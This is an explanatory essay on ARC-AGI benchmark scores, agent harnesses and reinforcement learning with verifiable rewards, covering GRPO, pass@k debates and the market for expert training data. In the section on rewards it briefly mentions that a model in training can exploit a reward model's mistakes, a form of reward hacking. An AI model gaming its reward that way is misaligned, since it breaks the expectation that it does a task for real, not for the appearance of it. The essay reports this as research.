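The winner of the first contest on version 1, in 2020, scored about 20% by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. By 2024 the best contest score was 53.5%, from test-time training, which adjusts a network's weights on the examples in the puzzle being solved. In December 2024 a preview of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7% within the foundation's spending limit, and 87.5% with about 172 times as much computation. OpenAI had trained that preview on 75% of the public training puzzles. The o3 released to customers was weaker, at least at the medium setting, for which *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports 53% on version 1 and 3% on version 2.

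The 2025 contest used version 2, with tight limits on computing power. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the winning entry scored 24% at a cost of 20 cents per puzzle. A team from NVIDIA had trained the winning model, which had 4 billion parameters, on synthetic puzzles. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports the results that the foundation announced on 4 December 2026. Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25% on the hidden puzzles, and three other teams passed 85%. The best commercial model on version 2, GPT-6.2, has scored 95.8%.

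Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose even faster. The table gives percentage scores on the semi-private games from the foundation's launch paper, Faisal's report, and ARC Prize's *Results* and *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The standard harness is the same for every developer's models, while the Provider Adapter uses the memory features a developer built for its own model.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
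|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5 | – |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8 | – |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| 13 October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8 | 97.5 |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2 | 97.7 |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3 | 100 |

Between these, on 24 July, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%. Models have therefore reached the human baseline with the Provider Adapter but not yet with the standard harness. Still, Astra's 62.7% on the harder hidden games is above the 48% that OpenAI estimates for the average participant on the easier public ones, so Astra probably already outperformed most of the people tested. The 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 a game, while the foundation paid its participants about $13 per attempted game before bonuses.

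### What the harness changes

The standard harness in July discarded the model's private reasoning after each move. It kept only the model's visible replies and a record of moves in the prompt, and deleted the oldest part once this history passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized old history instead of deleting it, a method it calls compaction. With these changes, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as many tokens.

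The same model scored much higher on the same 25 games with more elaborate harnesses. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) reports 85.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol in a harness that requires the model to predict the result of each batch of moves before making it. Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, report 95.35%. Their harness, Schema, has the model write the rules of the game as a program, check the program against everything that has happened so far, and run it to plan moves. With Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, it reached about 99%. Both totals are somewhat inflated because they used a stronger model or setting to rerun every game that scored below 80, and kept the higher score. NVIDIA (2026) reports 100% for Claude Opus 5 in another harness.

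Results on the public games are weak evidence, however, because people can study the games before designing a harness. To show this, the foundation released a program that scores 100% on them by replaying human moves. Before the launch, it also hired researchers to build harnesses and let them see only three of the games. Their harness raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game they had not seen, but left it at 0% on another. *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026), which describes another system that models each game as a program, acknowledges that only the hidden games can show whether its tools are general.

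PRO-LONG is a useful case because it gives the model so little advice about how to play. Its instructions run to only about 30 lines. After each move, the harness adds the move, the model's plan and the resulting grid to a log, which the model can search with code. Fox and colleagues compared it with the same coding agent without the log, which could still write its own notes. The log raised scores on the public games by an average of 18 percentage points. Note-taking tools added little once the agent had the log. Models often seem unable to predict which details will matter later, so a complete record is better than a summary. Fable 5 reached 97.4% when the better of two runs on each game was counted.

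The best evidence that a harness can also help on hidden games comes from the contest. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system built on an open model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which Frieder compressed to run on a single graphics card without internet access. The system scored 75.56% on the contest's public leaderboard for version 3 and 87.22% on the version 2 leaderboard. In the games, the agent tries short batches of moves and keeps files of confirmed rules, rejected ideas and reusable code. It doesn't train any weights on the test games, so whatever it learns about a game is in its context and files. Frieder credits many small choices rather than any single one.

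But Frieder designed those files for this kind of game. Recording which hypotheses have been ruled out is part of the scientific method, and here a person told the agent to do it. Under Chollet's developer-aware standard, some of the credit for the 75.56% goes to Frieder. The choice of model also affects the score. In the harness that *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* describes, GPT-5.5 scored 50.2% on the public games and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 85.1%.

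In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet rules out harnesses that are custom-made for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format. He accepts general settings that a developer offers to all its customers and did not create for ARC-AGI-3, provided the settings and costs are public. The Provider Adapter follows this rule.

That seems right if the aim is to find out whether a model can learn a new game, since people also remember what they were thinking a minute ago. The standard harness is better for comparing developers, and ARC Prize still thinks a future AGI should manage with it. Astra's scores also suggest that the standard harness partly measures something other than learning. With the adapter, Astra scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at every level of reasoning effort, including none. With the standard harness, its scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%,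 and it did better with no reasoning (35.2%) than with low reasoning (17.5%). If there is no private reasoning to preserve when reasoning effort is set to none, most of the adapter's benefit at that setting must come from how it handles a long history.

### How models lost and then won

In spring 2026 the best models could hardly play the ARC-AGI-3 games. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 replays to explain why. The most common failure was noticing what a key did without forming a theory of how the game worked. In one game, cd82, the player turns a container and dips it in paint to copy a pattern. Opus 4.7 had seen both actions by its sixth move, but it never combined them and scored 0%.

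Models also mistook the games for familiar ones. GPT-5.5 played a game about matching key combinations as if it were Breakout, and on other games it considered Tetris, Frogger and Pong. Finishing a level could reinforce a wrong theory. In ka59, Opus 4.7 cleared the first level in 37 moves using the mistaken theory that a click teleported its character. The second level required pushing and matching shapes, but the model kept clicking. Opus tended to settle too quickly on a wrong theory, while GPT-5.5 often mentioned the right one but did not commit to it.

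The harness may partly explain this, because a model that loses its reasoning after every move will struggle to stick to a theory. In PRO-LONG, GPT-5.5 scored 41.2% on the public games, compared with 0.43% on the semi-private ones in the standard harness. The public games are easier, but that is unlikely to account for a nearly hundredfold difference, so the model must already have had much of the ability to learn these games.

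Astra succeeded by writing compact rules. In its notes, it recorded objects, positions and the effect of each control in a shorthand it made up for each game. One plan in the game s5i5 reads "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where 8 and 10 are colours that identify two mechanisms. When ARC Prize ran Astra in PRO-LONG, where it could also write code, Astra built software for each game. In tu93, a maze with guards, it began with a program for finding routes, added rules for combat and moving patrols, and wrote another program to check its predictions against what happened.

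This is much like EMPA's approach. EMPA, the program that learned simple video games about as fast as people do, guessed their rules and simulated them. Its developers gave it a language for writing the rules, but nobody gave Astra one for these games. Astra presumably drew on the programming and mathematics in its training data.

Astra scored 98.6% in its run at maximum effort with the adapter, using fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Before the launch, ARC Prize expected that even an AI that could finish the games would need far more exploration than people. It later found that frontier models generally play about as efficiently as people once they understand a game.

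These figures don't quite show that Astra learns from less experience than people. The move counts include both exploring a level and carrying out the solution. A model that plans the shortest route perfectly saves moves on the solution, so it could explore more than a person and still use fewer moves in total. People also had limited time and no code or notepad, and they were paid by the session. The foundation has estimated the fewest moves each level requires once a player understands it. Researchers could subtract these and compare exploration alone, which would be a better measure of sample efficiency than the total.

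### Networks trained from scratch

Astra had been trained on an enormous amount of text before it saw its first game, but a solver needs surprisingly little of that for the grid puzzles. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small transformer from random weights in an hour and a half on one consumer graphics card. Its only training data were about 1,000 puzzles, including the example pairs from the test puzzles but not the test answers. It scored 44% on the public evaluation puzzles of version 1 and 7% on version 2.

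Others got similar results. ARC Prize gave its 2025 paper prize to the Tiny Recursive Model, which scores about 45% on version 1. It also reports scores of 20% to 34% for CompressARC, a system with no pretraining. In the 2026 contest, a network of 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard for version 2, higher than the 2025 winner's score. Case and Danger's program, described in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, uses no neural network. It searches for short rules that reproduce the examples, and it solved 13.33% of the public evaluation puzzles of version 2 with about 30 seconds of computing per puzzle.

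These systems can only solve grid puzzles. A system can therefore score 45% on version 1, or get a sizeable score on version 2, without any general intelligence. The systems are more impressive as examples of sample efficiency, since Vakde's network was trained on less data than a language model processes in a fraction of a second of training. But he points out that every concept in the evaluation puzzles of version 1 also occurs in the training puzzles, so the network only had to recombine concepts from its training.

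The games seem to be different. Nobody has shown that a network can get anywhere near 75% on them without pretraining, though few people have had time to try. In a preview contest in summer 2025, first place went to a small network that learned during play which moves would change the screen. It scored 12.58% on three hidden games, and the foundation describes the network's method as an informed search for winning moves, not as understanding. Frieder's system and the winner of ARC Prize's mid-2026 prize for version 3 both use pretrained language models.

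### Practice, borrowed ideas and knowledge

A sceptic can attribute much of the rise in scores on the first two versions to practice. Anyone can have a model invent grid puzzles, solve them, check the answers automatically and train on the solutions that pass. After millions of such puzzles, a new one is likely to resemble something in the training data. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that this has happened, intentionally or not, and gives an example. The foundation gave Gemini 3 a puzzle as numbers, without naming the test or mentioning colours. In its reasoning, the model still referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours ARC uses for those numbers.

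The example proves that the model had seen ARC material, but not how much this helped. The results for other models are stronger evidence. In ARC Prize's list, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Inkling 2 Small, a model from Thinking Machines, both score 96.5% on version 1, and their scores on version 2 are close (83.9% and 81.7%). On version 3, Sonnet scores 72.44% and Inkling 2.55%. Some of that gap may come from the harness, which is not listed. Even so, a model can evidently do very well on the grids without being able to learn a simple game, so high scores on the first two versions are poor evidence of general competence.

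Practice may also have raised the scores on the games. Developers have had 25 public games to imitate since March, and outsiders don't know how many similar games the newest models trained on. The foundation tried to limit the benefit by making the hidden games unlike the public ones. Opus 4.6 provides better evidence that practice isn't the whole explanation, because it came out before the launch, when only three preview games were public. It scored 0.5% in the standard harness but 42.4% on the public games in PRO-LONG, so it had acquired much of the skill without large-scale practice on this kind of game. Practice might still account for some of the rise from 42.4% to 100%.

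Another doubt concerns priors, because people designed the tests and chose rules that people find natural. *ARC Is a Vision Problem!* (2025), by Hu and colleagues, treats the version 1 puzzles as pictures instead of text and reaches 60.4% with image networks trained from scratch. These networks have useful assumptions about space built in, which suggests that part of what looks like reasoning in these puzzles is seeing. This puts language models at a disadvantage, because they usually receive a game's grid as 4,096 characters, while a person sees shapes at a glance. Chollet deliberately limited the tests to a human scope, so none of the three shows how well a system would learn something that people find unnatural.

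The most serious objection, sometimes called knowledge-dependent overfitting, comes from the foundation itself. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, reasoning models can automate a field if the underlying model knows enough about it and answers can be checked exactly. They adapt to new problems within such a field but do poorly outside it, whereas human reasoning, the paper argues, does not depend on knowledge of the field in this way. That last claim is too strong, because people rely heavily on priors in unfamiliar video games. But the objection fits the games of ARC-AGI-3 well. They have exact rules, the same move always has the same effect, and finishing a level shows the player that something worked. Models have also been trained on text about thousands of games and are excellent at programming.

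The results count against the simplest version of broad but narrow competence, in which a model stays poor at anything new until someone collects data about it. Astra played 55 games with unfamiliar rules and learned nearly all of them from its own moves, with its weights unchanged. The results do not show whether it could do the same when it cannot write the rules down as a program, or when it gets no signal that it has succeeded.

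In a post that Chollet reviewed before publication, ARC Prize calls Astra a step change and meaningful progress towards generalisation, but not AGI. It notes that the games have fixed mechanics and definite goals, unlike most of the real world. The foundation is now working on ARC-AGI-4, which will test invention.

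## What reinforcement learning on expert examples teaches

GPT-6 Astra learned the games of ARC-AGI-3 with its weights unchanged, but it relied on planning and programming skills from earlier training. Developers build many such skills by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which an automatic check scores the model's attempts. This method may only refine what experts have already shown a model, in which case training on a wide range of tasks will produce many narrow skills, or it may also teach the model things that nobody has shown it.

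### One training step

Suppose the task is to count the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 that are divisible by neither 2 nor 5. The model writes 16 attempts, which differ because the software picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities. Twelve attempts subtract the 500 multiples of 2 and the 200 multiples of 5 and answer 300. The other four also add back the 100 multiples of 10, which were subtracted twice, and answer 400. A program compares each final answer with the stored correct answer, 400, and gives a reward of 1 if they match and 0 if they don't.

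GRPO then converts the rewards into advantages:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / sd(r).

Here rᵢ is the reward of attempt i, and mean(r) and sd(r) are the mean and standard deviation of all 16 rewards. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each correct attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to whichever result is rare:

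| Correct attempts out of 16 | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 | 0.26 | −3.87 |
| 16 | 0 | – |

Finally, training changes the weights in the direction of the average of Aᵢ · ∇ log P(attempt i), where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the weights. This makes the four correct attempts more likely and the twelve wrong ones less likely. The log-probability of an attempt is the sum over its tokens, so everything in a successful attempt becomes more likely, including any unnecessary steps. On the next problem of this kind, the model is slightly more likely to check for double subtraction.

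Older methods train a second network to estimate how well an attempt should do. GRPO instead uses the average score of a group of attempts, so it usually needs many more attempts per task, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains.

The reward can come from a fixed program or from a reward model, a network trained to predict which answers people would prefer. *What Broke & Why* recommends a program wherever possible, because it takes very little compute and always gives the same answer the same score, while a reward model is an approximation whose mistakes the model in training can exploit. But no program can determine whether a letter to a grieving client is tactful. For fields where a program can't check answers, *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) proposes training models to reason from expert demonstrations.

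### When every attempt fails

A group in which all attempts fail teaches the model nothing, as the first row of the table shows. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, a group of n attempts contains at least one success with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For groups of 16 this gives:

| Chance of success per attempt | Groups with at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 81% |
| 1 in 100 | 15% |
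| 1 in 1,000 | 1.6% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0016%, or one group in 62,500 |

With 48 tasks per update, a typical number in small experiments, a model with a one-in-a-million chance of success per attempt would have a success to learn from in about one of every 1,300 updates. Making more attempts per task raises the chance of a success only in proportion to the compute used. With 1,600 attempts per task, one task in 625 would produce a success.

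*Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that rewards are especially rare in fields and styles of reasoning that are new to the model. The model would have the most to learn in these fields. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) proves that rewarding final answers can fail to teach even very simple combinations of steps when the starting model is poor. In such a model, a correct intermediate step may not lead to a correct answer often enough for training to favour it.

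### How experts raise the chance

Suppose a task takes six steps, and a model gets each step right one time in ten. It then completes the task one time in a million. If fine-tuning on experts' worked solutions raises the success rate on each step to one in two, the model completes the task one time in 64, and 22% of groups of 16 attempts contain at least one success.

Experts can also write a rubric that gives credit for each completed step. Even without demonstrations, 81% of groups would then contain an attempt that gets at least the first step right, and training could favour that attempt over the others. Alternatively, the developers could build a curriculum that starts with tasks needing only the first two steps and moves to longer ones as the model improves. The model would complete one in a hundred of the two-step tasks at first, so 15% of groups would contain a success.

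Demonstrations, rubrics and curricula all depend on someone who already knows the field. Writing a demonstration requires solving the task, writing a rubric requires knowing what a good solution contains, and designing a curriculum requires knowing which easy tasks lead to the hard one. Patel says this is why developers need expert examples "in every single field and skill".

A small number of expert examples can make a large difference. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, worked with five small models and three sets of maths problems. They gave each model 256 attempts at every training problem to find those it could barely solve or not solve at all. They picked 20 of these, fine-tuned the model on a stronger model's solutions to them, and used ordinary GRPO to train it on a suitable range of problems. They ran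 this cycle three times.

Before training, the five models had a total of 538 failures on the test problems, where a failure means that a model produced no correct answer in 256 attempts. After training, they solved 226 of these but failed on 38 problems they had solved before. The share of test problems solved within 256 attempts rose by 9.8 percentage points on average, while GRPO without the teacher's solutions lowered it by 0.5 points.

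In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) measured how much earlier exposure a model needs before reinforcement learning can teach it to solve a kind of problem. They trained small networks from scratch on artificial arithmetic problems written as stories, so they knew exactly what was in each network's training data. One kind of story was common in pretraining and another was rare, but both required the same arithmetic. When the rare kind made up 0.1% of the pretraining data or less, reinforcement learning could not teach the network to solve such problems. At 1% it could, even for problems with 20 operations, although the pretraining examples of that kind had only two.

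This suggests that experts don't need to demonstrate every difficult task, as long as the model has been trained on the basics of the field. But 1% of these networks' pretraining data was up to 100 million tokens, so even sparse exposure is a lot by human standards.

Developers can reduce their dependence on experts when software can both invent tasks and check the answers. *ReSyn* (2026) generates collections of such tasks automatically. This approach works for puzzles with exact rules, but it is much harder for legal advice or medical diagnosis, where a person has to say what a good answer is.

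### The market for expert knowledge

AI companies buy much of this knowledge from contractors they find through intermediaries such as Mercor, Scale AI, Surge AI and Handshake AI. Patel describes job listings for people who turn old documents into polished Word files, lawyers who write realistic due-diligence reports for mergers, and consultants who draft market research. Other contractors grade a model's answers. *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that a civil rights attorney can earn $400 an hour without a client.

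The best public figures are for Mercor and come from a financial document that The Information obtained. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese account of that reporting, puts Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026 at $614 million, up 70% from a year earlier. About 91% came from companies that develop AI models. Mercor pays roughly two thirds of its revenue to contractors, or about $410 million in those six months. Even if every contractor earned $400 an hour, that would pay for a million hours of work, and many earn less.

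In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, Mercor's chief executive, Foody (2026), announced in November 2026 that the company had raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion. He says that demand for specialised knowledge grows as models become more capable. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but Mercor's revenue supports him so far. Demand is also spreading, and The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reports that Mercor hopes to win Chinese developers as customers.

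Part of the market is moving from examples to environments, which are software simulations where a model can practise a job and get a score. In July 2026 Mercor bought Deeptune, a start-up that designs them. According to 茄子, some researchers think environments could replace human feedback in some cases. Once an environment is built, a model can attempt the job any number of times, but the designers still have to know what a finished job looks like.

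Outsiders can't tell which occupations developers have covered in training, but public tests cover few occupations. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* reports that 208 of 923 US occupations have at least one task covered by five or more test questions. These include 29 of the 36 occupations in computing and mathematics but only 12 of the 89 among healthcare practitioners. If developers train where they can measure progress, their models' abilities will be similarly uneven.

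### More reliable or more able

Training can turn a success that occurs one time in a hundred into one that occurs nearly every time. Researchers disagree about whether this adds abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable. They usually study the question with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. If c of n sampled attempts are correct, the standard estimate is 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. With 2 correct attempts out of 10, pass@1 is 20% and pass@5 is 78%.

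Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning in mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. Trained models did better with one attempt, but the untrained (base) models caught up and overtook them as k grew. In one experiment, they trained a model of 7 billion parameters on 2,000 competition problems and also tested it on 821 new ones. The scores are percentages:

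| Updates | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

The model became far more reliable but solved slightly fewer problems within 256 attempts. From update 150 onward, its one-attempt score rose by 16 points on the 2,000 training problems but only 3 on new ones, so the later training taught it little that applied beyond the training set. On 30 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, the base model solved 23 at least once, and a trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. Yue and colleagues conclude that the base model's abilities limit what the trained model can solve. They found that fine-tuning on a stronger model's solutions, however,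 raised the score for every number of attempts.

One objection to pass@k is that it counts lucky guesses as successes. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right answer 23% of the time. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, therefore counted an attempt only if its answer was right and another language model judged its reasoning correct. By this measure, a trained 32-billion-parameter model beat its base model at every k up to 1,024.

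Rewarding correct answers should improve reasoning, because correct reasoning produces them more often. Suppose 20% of attempts use correct reasoning, which gives the right answer 90% of the time, while faulty reasoning does so 30% of the time. If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average reward is 0.42, with a standard deviation of 0.49. Correct reasoning then has an average advantage of (0.9 − 0.42) / 0.49, or about 0.97, and faulty reasoning about −0.24. Training therefore favours correct reasoning on average, although it also reinforces faulty reasoning that happens to reach the right answer.

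This answers only part of Yue and colleagues' case. They read the reasoning behind the rarest correct answers and usually found at least one sound solution. They also saw the same pattern in programming, where guessing a program that passes every test is nearly impossible. Reinforcement learning also does not always improve reasoning in practice. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) found that when models were trained on 40 puzzle tasks, their answers came to depend less on the written reasoning in 19 of them. Fine-tuning the models on a few good examples of reasoning beforehand mostly helped.

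Another objection is that the training was too small in scale to reveal the method's limits. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert, quoted in The Decoder, points out that many of the models were trained only on two narrow collections of maths problems. Yue agrees that commercial models also go through other kinds of training.

NVIDIA's ProRL models are a better test because they had unusually long reinforcement learning. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) compared them with their base model, using 1,024 to 16,384 attempts per question. The second ProRL model solved 48 questions that the base model never solved, 39 of them outside mathematics, but it never solved 175 that the base model did. Some of these differences are luck, because a rare success can appear in one run and not the next, but luck alone would not produce nearly four times as many losses as gains.

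A language model that never succeeded at a task in testing could still succeed at it, because the model gives every possible text some probability, however small. Zero successes in 8,192 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.04%. If any chance above zero counts as an existing ability, neither reinforcement learning nor any other method can add a new one. A more useful test is whether training makes the model reliable at tasks where its chance of success was previously too small to observe in practice.

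By that standard, even a gain in reliability can matter a great deal. Wu and colleagues report that on a hard graph-colouring task, ProRL got 96% right in one attempt and the base model 12%, although both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. Reliability also compounds over long tasks. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time will complete a hundred-step task about once in 38,000 attempts, while one that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete it in about 37% of attempts.

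Zhang and colleagues reconcile many of the conflicting results. They pretrained their networks on problems with 2 to 10 operations and then applied GRPO at several levels of difficulty. Pass@128 never improved on problems within that range, but it improved by up to 42 percentage points on harder ones when the practice problems had 11 to 14 operations, which the base network could sometimes solve. Yue and colleagues had mostly tested mathematics and programming, which pretraining covers heavily, so they were likely to find gains in reliability. These experiments all used small or medium-sized models, so they leave open how much reinforcement learning adds to the frontier models of late 2026.

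### A puzzle language without worked solutions

*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest evidence that reward can teach something new. The paper adapts Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. It introduces a new programming language for the factories and new puzzles, so no training data contained solutions in that language. On one family of puzzles, a model with 4 billion parameters never succeeded in 128 attempts.

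The model made no progress when trained using GRPO with a pass-or-fail reward, as expected from the arithmetic. Sun and colleagues then rewarded it for the share of test cases each program passed. This produced only a few complete solutions, but they were enough for pass-or-fail training to work. After the switch back, the model's pass rate stayed below 1% for about 450 updates and then rose abruptly to nearly 100%.

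Nobody had demonstrated a solution, but people wrote the rules of the language, the 742 training puzzles and the test cases, and they chose when to switch rewards. Practice on easier puzzles could replace the partial credit, depending on the type of puzzle. Practice on recognising patterns in the tape led to success, while equally difficult practice on reading the tape as a binary number did not. On a harder family of puzzles, partial credit rose a little, but complete solutions stayed at zero.

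### Imitation and reward when the rules change

Demonstrations raise the chance of success, but a model that only imitates them may learn the wrong lesson. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025), Chu, Zhai and colleagues trained an 11-billion-parameter model on a card game and a navigation task. In the game, the model had to combine four cards into an expression equal to 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In the navigation task, the model trained with compass directions and was tested with "left" and "right". In both tests, the prompt stated the new rule. The table shows the percentage of card games solved and of navigation steps chosen correctly under the new rules.

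| Task | Before further training | After more fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards described in text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Cards shown as pictures | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Navigation from text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Navigation from pictures | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |

Fine-tuning made the model worse under the new rules every time, and reinforcement learning made it better. The drop from 80.8% to 1.3% probably happened because the model kept answering with compass directions, which is more a failure to follow the prompt than a loss of the ability to navigate. Reinforcement learning helped only modestly, and the model still failed at 85% of the card games. Chu and colleagues also had to do some fine-tuning first, because otherwise the model's output was too disorderly for reinforcement learning to work.

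The title draws too sharp a contrast for a general rule. Wu and colleagues trained versions of one maths model by each method on the same 103,000 varied problems. Given 256 attempts at each question in a science and maths set, the fine-tuned version solved 67% and the reinforcement-learned version 55%, though the reinforcement-learned version did better with a single attempt. Fine-tuning on one fixed rule teaches that rule, but varied demonstrations from a stronger model can include methods that the learner would hardly ever find by itself.

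### From trained fields to untrained ones

Reinforcement learning in one field sometimes improves performance in others, as we would expect if it built general competence. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) trained a specialist model in each of four fields and calculated each specialist's theoretically guaranteed minimum accuracy in the other three. The guarantee was higher than the base model's in 9 of the 12 pairings, by up to 25.9 percentage points. Every specialist improved at general reasoning. But no specialist from another field had a guarantee above 13% for writing SQL database queries, and training on SQL lowered the guarantee for mathematics. *Transferability for General Reasoning* (2026) also found that transfer depends heavily on the field of practice, and it uses estimates of that transfer to choose what a model practises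 next.

A model can transfer gains between fields without having learned something general. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) trained models on ordinary chat requests with a reward model and found that they improved at mathematics and code almost as much as models trained on mathematics. Chat contains little mathematics, so much of the improvement probably came from drawing out what the models already knew. Rewards from an automatic check, however, brought only limited gains on open-ended requests, whatever the models were trained on.

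Within a field, a model that learns individual skills does not automatically learn to combine them. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, trained models either on single operations, such as inserting a number into a list, or on sequences of them. Models trained on sequences also improved at single operations, but those trained on single operations hardly improved at sequences. Sequences are harder because an early mistake makes the later steps wrong, and because long sequences produce lists unlike those in the single-operation training.

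Training on short combinations helps models with longer ones. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined maths problems in pairs, so that the answer to one became a number in the next. A 4-billion-parameter model trained on these pairs solved 69% of chains of three, compared with 40% for the same model trained on separate problems. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, found that models trained on a number puzzle could reuse partial solutions in arrangements they had not been trained on.

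Sun and colleagues' results suggest that this kind of transfer stops when a problem needs a new idea. They trained the 4-billion-parameter model to write programs that simulate bouncing balls, with separate exercises for features such as gravity and moving walls. The trained model got 60% to 70% right when a problem combined two of these features, compared with almost none before training. This looks better than He and colleagues' result, probably because a programmer can often join two pieces of code without a new idea. The model stayed near zero on problems that did need one, such as recognising starting conditions that make the motion repeat exactly.

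### Checks that need no known answer

The advantage formula does not depend on where a successful attempt came from. This means a model can learn from a solution that no expert demonstrated, as long as some attempts succeed and the check detects them.

How far this training can improve a model depends on how its answers are checked. In the counting task, somebody had to work out the answer, 400, before training could start. But a set of tests can confirm that a program sorts lists correctly without containing a sorting program, and Lean accepts any valid proof of a theorem, including one that nobody had found before. With checks like these, a model can surpass the people who trained it. Each success also makes the model more likely to repeat the steps that led to it, which can help it solve harder tasks that use the same steps. Board games suit the method especially well, since the rules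 determine who has won and a program that plays against itself, such as AlphaZero, always has an opponent of its own strength.

Both conditions are hard to meet in a new science. The model may be so unlikely to produce the first good theory that it never does. Even if it did, the experiment needed to confirm the theory might not exist yet.

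## Inventing knowledge without examples to copy

Whether a solution that nobody demonstrated to a model counts as invented knowledge depends on how much it adds to what people already know. Invention comes in at least five degrees:

- Applying a known method to a new case. A surveyor uses ordinary trigonometry to find the height of a new tower.
- Combining known methods. An engineer joins a published way of filtering data to a published way of training a network, and nobody has used the two together before.
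- Finding a new construction for a stated problem. Someone else has said what a solution must do, but it needs an object or a step that nobody has described. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two 2-by-2 matrices (square tables of numbers) with seven multiplications instead of the usual eight.
- Forming a new concept. Gregor Mendel explained the traits of his pea plants by supposing that parents pass on separate hereditary units, and biologists later built genetics on the idea.
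- Choosing a new problem. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, recalls a conjecture that he and Andris Ambainis posed in 2009 because it would rule out a class of quantum speed-ups. An AI has now proved it, but two people saw that it was worth asking.

This is only roughly an order of difficulty. A great proof can be harder than a minor concept, and anyone can pose a problem, though few pose good ones. The degrees also differ in how much help the solver gets. Someone looking for a new construction works towards a goal someone else has set, while someone forming a concept or choosing a problem also has to decide what would count as progress.

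### People without a teacher

Byrnes argues that because humans invented language, mathematics and science without anyone to teach them, a machine with general intelligence should be able to do the same if it has others like it to work with and a world to explore. Byrnes is extremely confident that no training environment would get a collaborating group of toy AI models to do this. If that is right, learning from human writing is a different ability from inventing the knowledge it contains.

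Humanity as a whole had no teacher, but everyone who has added to mathematics first learned a language from other people, and nearly all of them learned earlier mathematics too. A critic of Byrnes pointed out that some brilliant people had little schooling, but that he knew of none who grew up without human company. The critic also doubted that people invented language the way Edsger Dijkstra invented his shortest-path algorithm, since scholars still dispute how language began. Byrnes has some good evidence on this point, because deaf children who met at new schools in Nicaragua from the late 1970s created a sign language within a generation, although no adult there knew one to teach them. But children may have an inborn aptitude for language that they don't have for calculus.

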